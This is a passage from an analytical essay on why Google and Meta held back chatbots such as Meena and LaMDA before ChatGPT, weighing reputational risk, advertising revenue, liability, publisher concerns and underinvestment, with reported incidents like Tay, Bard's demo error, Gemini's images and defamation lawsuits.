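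Even if the error moved the price, investors may have been reacting to a sign that Google was behind Microsoft and would lose searches, rather than punishing it for carelessness. The analysts whom Coulter and Bensinger quoted talked mostly about competition. In that case, the fall reflects doubts about Google's product more than damage to its reputation, and those doubts would count against the capability claim.

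A clearer case of reputational damage came a year later, in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced historically false pictures, including racially diverse Nazis, and Google paused the feature. Alphabet's shares lost $90 billion in value, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed insufficient testing, and chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results unacceptable. This was the kind of public failure that LeCun had described, and much of the anger was political. But the fall in market value was not a cash expense for Alphabet, and Gemini still became one of the most widely used chatbots.

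Lawsuits are a more direct cost, and OpenAI has faced them as well as Google and Meta. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. In April 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias. Starbuck sued Google in October over other false statements. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, also sued Google in 2025, over AI-written search results that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing the company.

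OpenAI fought its case and won, while Meta settled. This is weak evidence that a large company has more to lose from a public fight, because it rests on a single settlement and the cases differed in their facts. For instance, the journalist in the Walters case did not believe what ChatGPT told him. Even the largest of these claims is tiny compared with Google's profits. If the incumbents were right to be afraid in 2022, it was much more because of what users, advertisers and politicians might do than because of defamation law.

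### Microsoft, GPT-2 and Claude

Microsoft had as much reason as any company to fear chatbots. In 2016 it put one called Tay on Twitter, and Meyer recalled that it was soon posting denials of the Holocaust. Microsoft took Tay offline within 48 hours, according to Bloomberg News. Seven years later Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft's demonstration of Bing contained worse errors than Bard's video. The chatbot summarised a financial report from the clothing company Gap and gave the adjusted operating margin as 5.9% instead of 3.9%. It also said that Gap expected sales to grow, when Gap expected them to fall (Gordon, 2023, *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*). Users then found that Bing could become argumentative. Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during a preview and wanted feedback, and it kept Bing running. Microsoft's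 shares rose by about 3% on the day Alphabet's fell, but nobody had yet published the errors in the Bing demonstration, so the rise doesn't show that investors forgave them.

Microsoft released a chatbot despite its size and reputation, so these alone aren't enough to hold a company back. It differed from Google in having little search advertising revenue to protect and a chance to take some of Google's. Its behaviour therefore fits the "less to gain" half of LeCun's argument better than the "more to lose" half. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI and, like Google, hadn't released such a chatbot until ChatGPT showed that the public would put up with fabrications.

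Two startups also held back models, though from LeCun's argument one would expect them to release, since neither had a large existing business to protect. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, but withheld the largest version, saying people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model that November. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly, it said, because it did not want to speed up the race to build more powerful AI. It released Claude in March 2023.

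No two of these releases differed only in the size of the company, because the models, their purposes, the promises made for them and the public's familiarity with chatbots also varied. The cases refute a simple rule that large companies hold back and small ones release, but they are far too few to measure how much size mattered. Claude's release weakens one piece of evidence that seemed to favour LeCun, Google's hurry to release a chatbot once ChatGPT was out. Anthropic had no established business to lose and also released its chatbot within four months of ChatGPT, so a company could have other reasons to wait for someone else to go first.

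## Testimony from inside: why Google and Meta waited

Most of the people who have explained why Google waited did so after ChatGPT had become a hit, so their explanations deserve some skepticism. Google's decisions before November 2022 are better evidence, although the public knows about most of them from later accounts.

### Meena and LaMDA inside Google

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started a chatbot as a side project. In the same year, Google adopted a set of AI principles that it later applied to its chatbots, including avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. The principles were partly a response to employee protests against a Pentagon drone contract and consumer complaints about Duplex,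 a Google program that phoned restaurants without disclosing that it was a bot.

By 2020 the chatbot was called Meena, and its developers wanted to release it, even if only in the limited way that OpenAI had first released GPT-2. Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until that year. Nemade was blunter when he later told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that Google's leaders always had public relations in mind and that Microsoft's experience with Tay was a concern on the project. Both explanations can be true, since a biased answer breaks the principles and also makes the news, but the first is the only one that Nemade says Google gave at the time.

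De Freitas kept trying, now with Noam Shazeer, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. The two asked Google to give outside researchers access and tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team experimented with letting LaMDA answer users' questions, but executives would not allow a public demo. Instead, in May 2021, Pichai presented two prerecorded conversations on stage, in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI.

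In October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, they said they had left Google to get the technology out, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*. The article described Google as guarding LaMDA closely while it developed safeguards against social risks. So Google was already cautious and did not invent that caution later to excuse being late. The article leaves open whether Google was more worried about harm to the public or to itself.

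Shazeer came closest to LeCun's argument in April 2023, on the No Priors podcast episode *Your AI Friends Have Awoken*. Asked why Google had not released LaMDA, he said that large companies worry about products that can say anything. He guessed that the decision came down to "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain", which is the decision rule in words. He also complained that an assistant with a single public persona has to avoid offending anyone, which makes it boring, much as LeCun had said of BlenderBot. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, he blamed "too much brand risk". By then Shazeer was running a startup that competed on its willingness to launch. He may also have been inferring the executives' motive, since he said "I would guess", an odd phrase from someone who had argued with them for a year or more.

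On the same podcast, Shazeer described how De Freitas had built Meena. Google gave him few staff, so he recruited colleagues who could spend a fifth of their time on their own projects, and he asked people for their allotted time on Google's AI chips. Some of the delay must have come from people who did not think the project mattered much. If Google's leaders had thought they had a world-changing product and were merely afraid to show it, they would hardly have left its inventor to ask colleagues for chip time.

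Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, according to Blake Lemoine, the engineer who became convinced that LaMDA was sentient. He said the company dropped the plan after his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. He is the only source the Journal cites for this episode, and his account gives him a large part in it. Google said his concerns had no merit and fired him after he published conversations with the chatbot. That August, Google let people try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in three structured demos, which 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* called much more limited than ChatGPT. Lemoine also told the Washington Post, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, that Google had planned a full release for the end of 2022. If he was right, LeCun's "won't" was too strong, because Google was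 delaying a release rather than ruling one out.

### What Google's leaders said after ChatGPT

About a week after ChatGPT's release, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether it was a "missed opportunity", given that Google had had LaMDA for a while. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving more conservatively, according to CNBC's report of the meeting, reproduced by Newsio (2022). He and Pichai said Google had similar capabilities but mistakes would hurt it more, because people have to trust what Google tells them. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* interpreted this to mean that a hateful or false chatbot could make users doubt Google's search results too.

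LeCun said the same thing about five weeks later, when CNBC's report was already public, so his agreement adds little to Dean's testimony.

Dean also said that the technology wasn't ready for a broad rollout. He joked that a chatbot that isn't sure of something will tell you that elephants lay the largest eggs. The Google employees he was addressing could check some of this because they had been chatting with internal versions during the pandemic. He is therefore unlikely to have said something plainly false about LaMDA, though "similar capabilities" is loose enough to describe a clearly worse product.

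NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes Pichai as saying in October 2025 that Google had been working on a chatbot but "hadn't quite gotten it to a level" where people would have been okay with Google releasing it. He said the chatbot still had a lot of issues and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that he again said Google faced a greater reputational risk than OpenAI.

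Pichai's standard depends on whose name is on the product, which is LeCun's point about motive. His remarks fit less well with LeCun's claim that "it's not because they can't". A chatbot with many unresolved problems may have been worse than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had plenty of problems too, and Pichai did not compare the two. His "few months" also conflicts with the account of Nemade, who told Kantrowitz that Google would have kept holding the technology back if OpenAI had not pushed it to act. Pichai was far better placed to know the plans for 2022, since Nemade had left the project two years earlier, but as chief executive he also had a strong reason to say that Google was nearly ready.

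Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, was harsher two months later, in a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). He said that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", which directly supports the claim about motive. But he also said that Google "messed up" after publishing the Transformer paper in 2017 by underinvesting for years, not taking the technology seriously enough and not necessarily putting money into scaling up the computing behind it.

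The second admission counts against LeCun's claim. If Google spent too little on larger models for several years, it probably had a weaker chatbot to hold back. Brin did say that Google had the research, the chips and the data centres, so it arguably had the means to build ChatGPT's equal, but LeCun's posts blur the difference between being able to build such a chatbot and having built one. Brin did not say how much of the delay came from fear and how much from neglect. He had also stepped back from daily work at Google for part of this period, so he did not see everything firsthand. Still, the admission of neglect deserves more weight than the talk of caution, because it reflects badly on the company.

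### The thin record on Meta

Nothing comparable exists for Meta. A single anonymous source told the Washington Post how the company reviewed its projects. Before launching a product or publishing research, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, employees had to answer questions about the risks of publicity, including how people might misinterpret the work. Public relations staff reviewed some projects, as did compliance experts, who checked them against Meta's 2011 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission on handling users' data. This account shows that Meta screened for bad publicity, but not that the screening ever stopped a chatbot. Both BlenderBot and Galactica got through.

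The New York Times reported the best evidence that people near the top of Meta had the worries LeCun described. Researchers in Paris had a language model called Genesis almost ready to release as open source, meaning that anyone could modify it. Five people familiar with the discussion said that Meta's legal and policy teams objected. The teams reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Meta's platforms and of the scrutiny that followed the 2016 election. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned him that open-sourcing AI could draw the attention of regulators who were already targeting Meta.

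However, the executives had this argument in early 2023, when ChatGPT was already a success. They were also debating whether to give away a model that Meta could never take back, which is a bigger step than putting a chatbot on a website. The cautious side lost the argument. In late January Zuckerberg told executives that AI was now a priority, and Meta soon released Genesis to about 4,000 outside researchers under the name LLaMA. Within days someone posted it on the message board 4chan. In June two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to complain, so the lawyers' fears had some basis.

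Reporting on the period before ChatGPT points more to a lack of interest at Meta than to caution. Fortune (2024) describes product teams that mostly wanted AI for particular jobs, such as tagging friends in photos, recommending posts and removing fake accounts. General-purpose AI was never Meta's main concern, and Zuckerberg was busy with the metaverse. None of these accounts describes anyone at Meta turning down a finished rival to ChatGPT in 2022 for fear of embarrassment. LeCun's explanation of what Meta did that year rests mostly on his own word.

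### Advertising, liability, publishers and demand

In 2021 Google's search team proposed a chatbot that would greet people on the results page and offer to answer their questions. According to a former employee cited in a Bloomberg Businessweek feature, reproduced by Administrata, the search division's leaders objected because they worried that Google's latest AI was not accurate enough and that, even if it worked perfectly, answering questions directly could upend the business of mixing links with advertisements.

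The second objection comes close to isolating the revenue motive. A chatbot that works perfectly never embarrasses anyone, so p in the decision rule is zero and fear of fabrications can't explain the delay. The managers still had a reason to say no, because even a perfect chatbot threatened existing revenue. This threat, which Arrow described, is "less to gain" in the strict sense. Search brought in $198 billion in 2024, almost 60% of Alphabet's sales. Google had faced the same problem with its voice assistant, and one former manager recalled that nobody knew how to put an advertisement on a spoken answer. Microsoft, by contrast, could use OpenAI's tools to improve the workplace software it sells, as Fortune (2023) observed.

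In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the antitrust case *United States v. Google* that Google illegally dominated search by paying Apple and others more than $26 billion to make its search engine the default, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, DOJ Go Back to Court to Fight Over Search Monopoly*. The ruling supports the assumption behind the replacement effect, that Google was a monopolist with existing profits to protect, but it is not evidence of why Google kept LaMDA internal.

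The government also suggested that the monopoly had delayed chatbots. At a hearing in April 2023, its lead lawyer, Kenneth Dintzer, wondered whether ChatGPT might otherwise have come six years earlier, but then called this one of the questions "none of us can answer", BW Businessworld reported. He made a better argument, reported by PYMNTS, that Google announced its own chatbot once Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing. He had the order slightly wrong, because Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event, but Microsoft's plans were already widely known.

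The trial also brought out internal documents from before ChatGPT, which are stronger evidence than the interviews. In early 2019 Google declared a "Code Yellow" because search might miss its revenue goal for the quarter, and reassigned engineers to find out why people were searching less. Ben Gomes, then the head of search, wrote in an email that "we are getting too involved with ads". The documents are about ordinary searches, not chatbots, but they make it more plausible that advertising influenced the 2021 decision.

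Liability was one of the things Google had to lose. A search engine that lists ten pages can blame the publisher if one is false, but a company that gives a single answer is responsible for it. A former Google AI researcher told the Washington Post that Google did not want that responsibility. Google was already cautious about direct answers in 2012, before the controversies over Tay and a supposedly sentient chatbot. According to the Bloomberg feature that Administrata reproduced, Google had built the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts for answering queries directly, and found it more than 95% accurate. But after the database gave a wrong answer in an internal presentation, executives refused to release it until engineers had improved it later that year. The episode is good evidence for LeCun, because Google held back a different product for the reason he gave.

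Publishers were another possible source of loss. If a chatbot condenses many websites into one paragraph, fewer people visit the websites, and Google was already feuding with news outlets. Fox Business reported that executives said internally that AI answers must not upset website owners and should include links to sources. But Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* pointed out that the AI search features Google presented in February 2023 had no links to sources. Google set this concern aside within weeks of a competitor's arrival, so it probably wasn't what had kept LaMDA unreleased for years.

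Failure to foresee demand is a rival to LeCun's explanation, since managers who see no market for a chatbot may hold one back even if they have no fear of releasing it. Brin's remarks and the shortage of chips for Meena both suggest this. So does the view of Nick Frosst, who left Google Brain and co-founded the startup Cohere, that big companies mostly use AI to improve their existing businesses. Google did have warning, though. De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots would transform search, and other employees had been sending memos about chat in search for years.

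But OpenAI did not foresee the demand either. The night before the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, expected at most one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes, according to a New York Times passage quoted by New Savanna (2023). If both companies expected little demand, low expectations alone can't explain why only one released its chatbot. OpenAI's smaller potential loss could explain the difference, as could its habit of learning from public use.

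### The reversal

Google changed its whole agenda within nine days, The New York Times reported. Pichai had decided to prepare a slate of AI products immediately, and Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to persuade the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council to drop their usual caution and do as they were told. Google's management declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten the review of possible harms. AI News (2023) noted that Pichai invited the founders, Larry Page and Brin, back for meetings on AI strategy. A former employee told Bloomberg that Google moved more than 1,000 engineers, about a fifth of those in search, to generative AI, but gave them only vague orders. Google released Bard in March.

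If the motive claim is right, companies should rush like this once waiting starts to hurt them. The expected penalty for a mistake, L in the decision rule, may also have fallen. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* argued that ChatGPT would draw criticism that would otherwise have gone to Google, and would teach people to be suspicious of chatbots. Pichai said in 2025 that he had been excited by ChatGPT because he knew "the window had shifted".

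Walker's errand suggests that caution had been holding products back. Otherwise, Pichai would not have needed the review council to give it up. The company's haste alone would not show this, because a company that had simply underrated chatbots would also have hurried once it saw millions of people using one. The Times, drawing on more than 80 interviews as well as documents and recordings, concluded that fears of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal trouble had slowed the big technology companies and mattered less once ChatGPT was out, but it did not say how much each fear contributed.

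Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, thought the company's pace had never depended on safety. She left in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, which Google denies. In January 2023 she told the Washington Post that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. She said the people who warned of harm had never had power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." She thought Google might now see a threat to its core business and decide to take the risk.

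Gebru had a grievance against Google and had been gone from the company for two years. But the "green lane" for faster safety reviews fits her account well, because a company governed by its safety reviewers would not have sped up their work in response to a competitor. She also agrees with LeCun more than her tone suggests. In her account, the risk to Google's reputation was real, and it held the company back as long as releasing a chatbot promised too little money. Unlike LeCun, she doesn't credit Google with prudence.

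Google told the Journal in 2023 that the chatbot had gone through many reviews over the years but had not been released more widely, for various reasons. A spokesman called De Freitas and Shazeer's work interesting for its time, but said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people could safely use every day. He also said Google had to be more thoughtful than smaller startups. Google said it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots.
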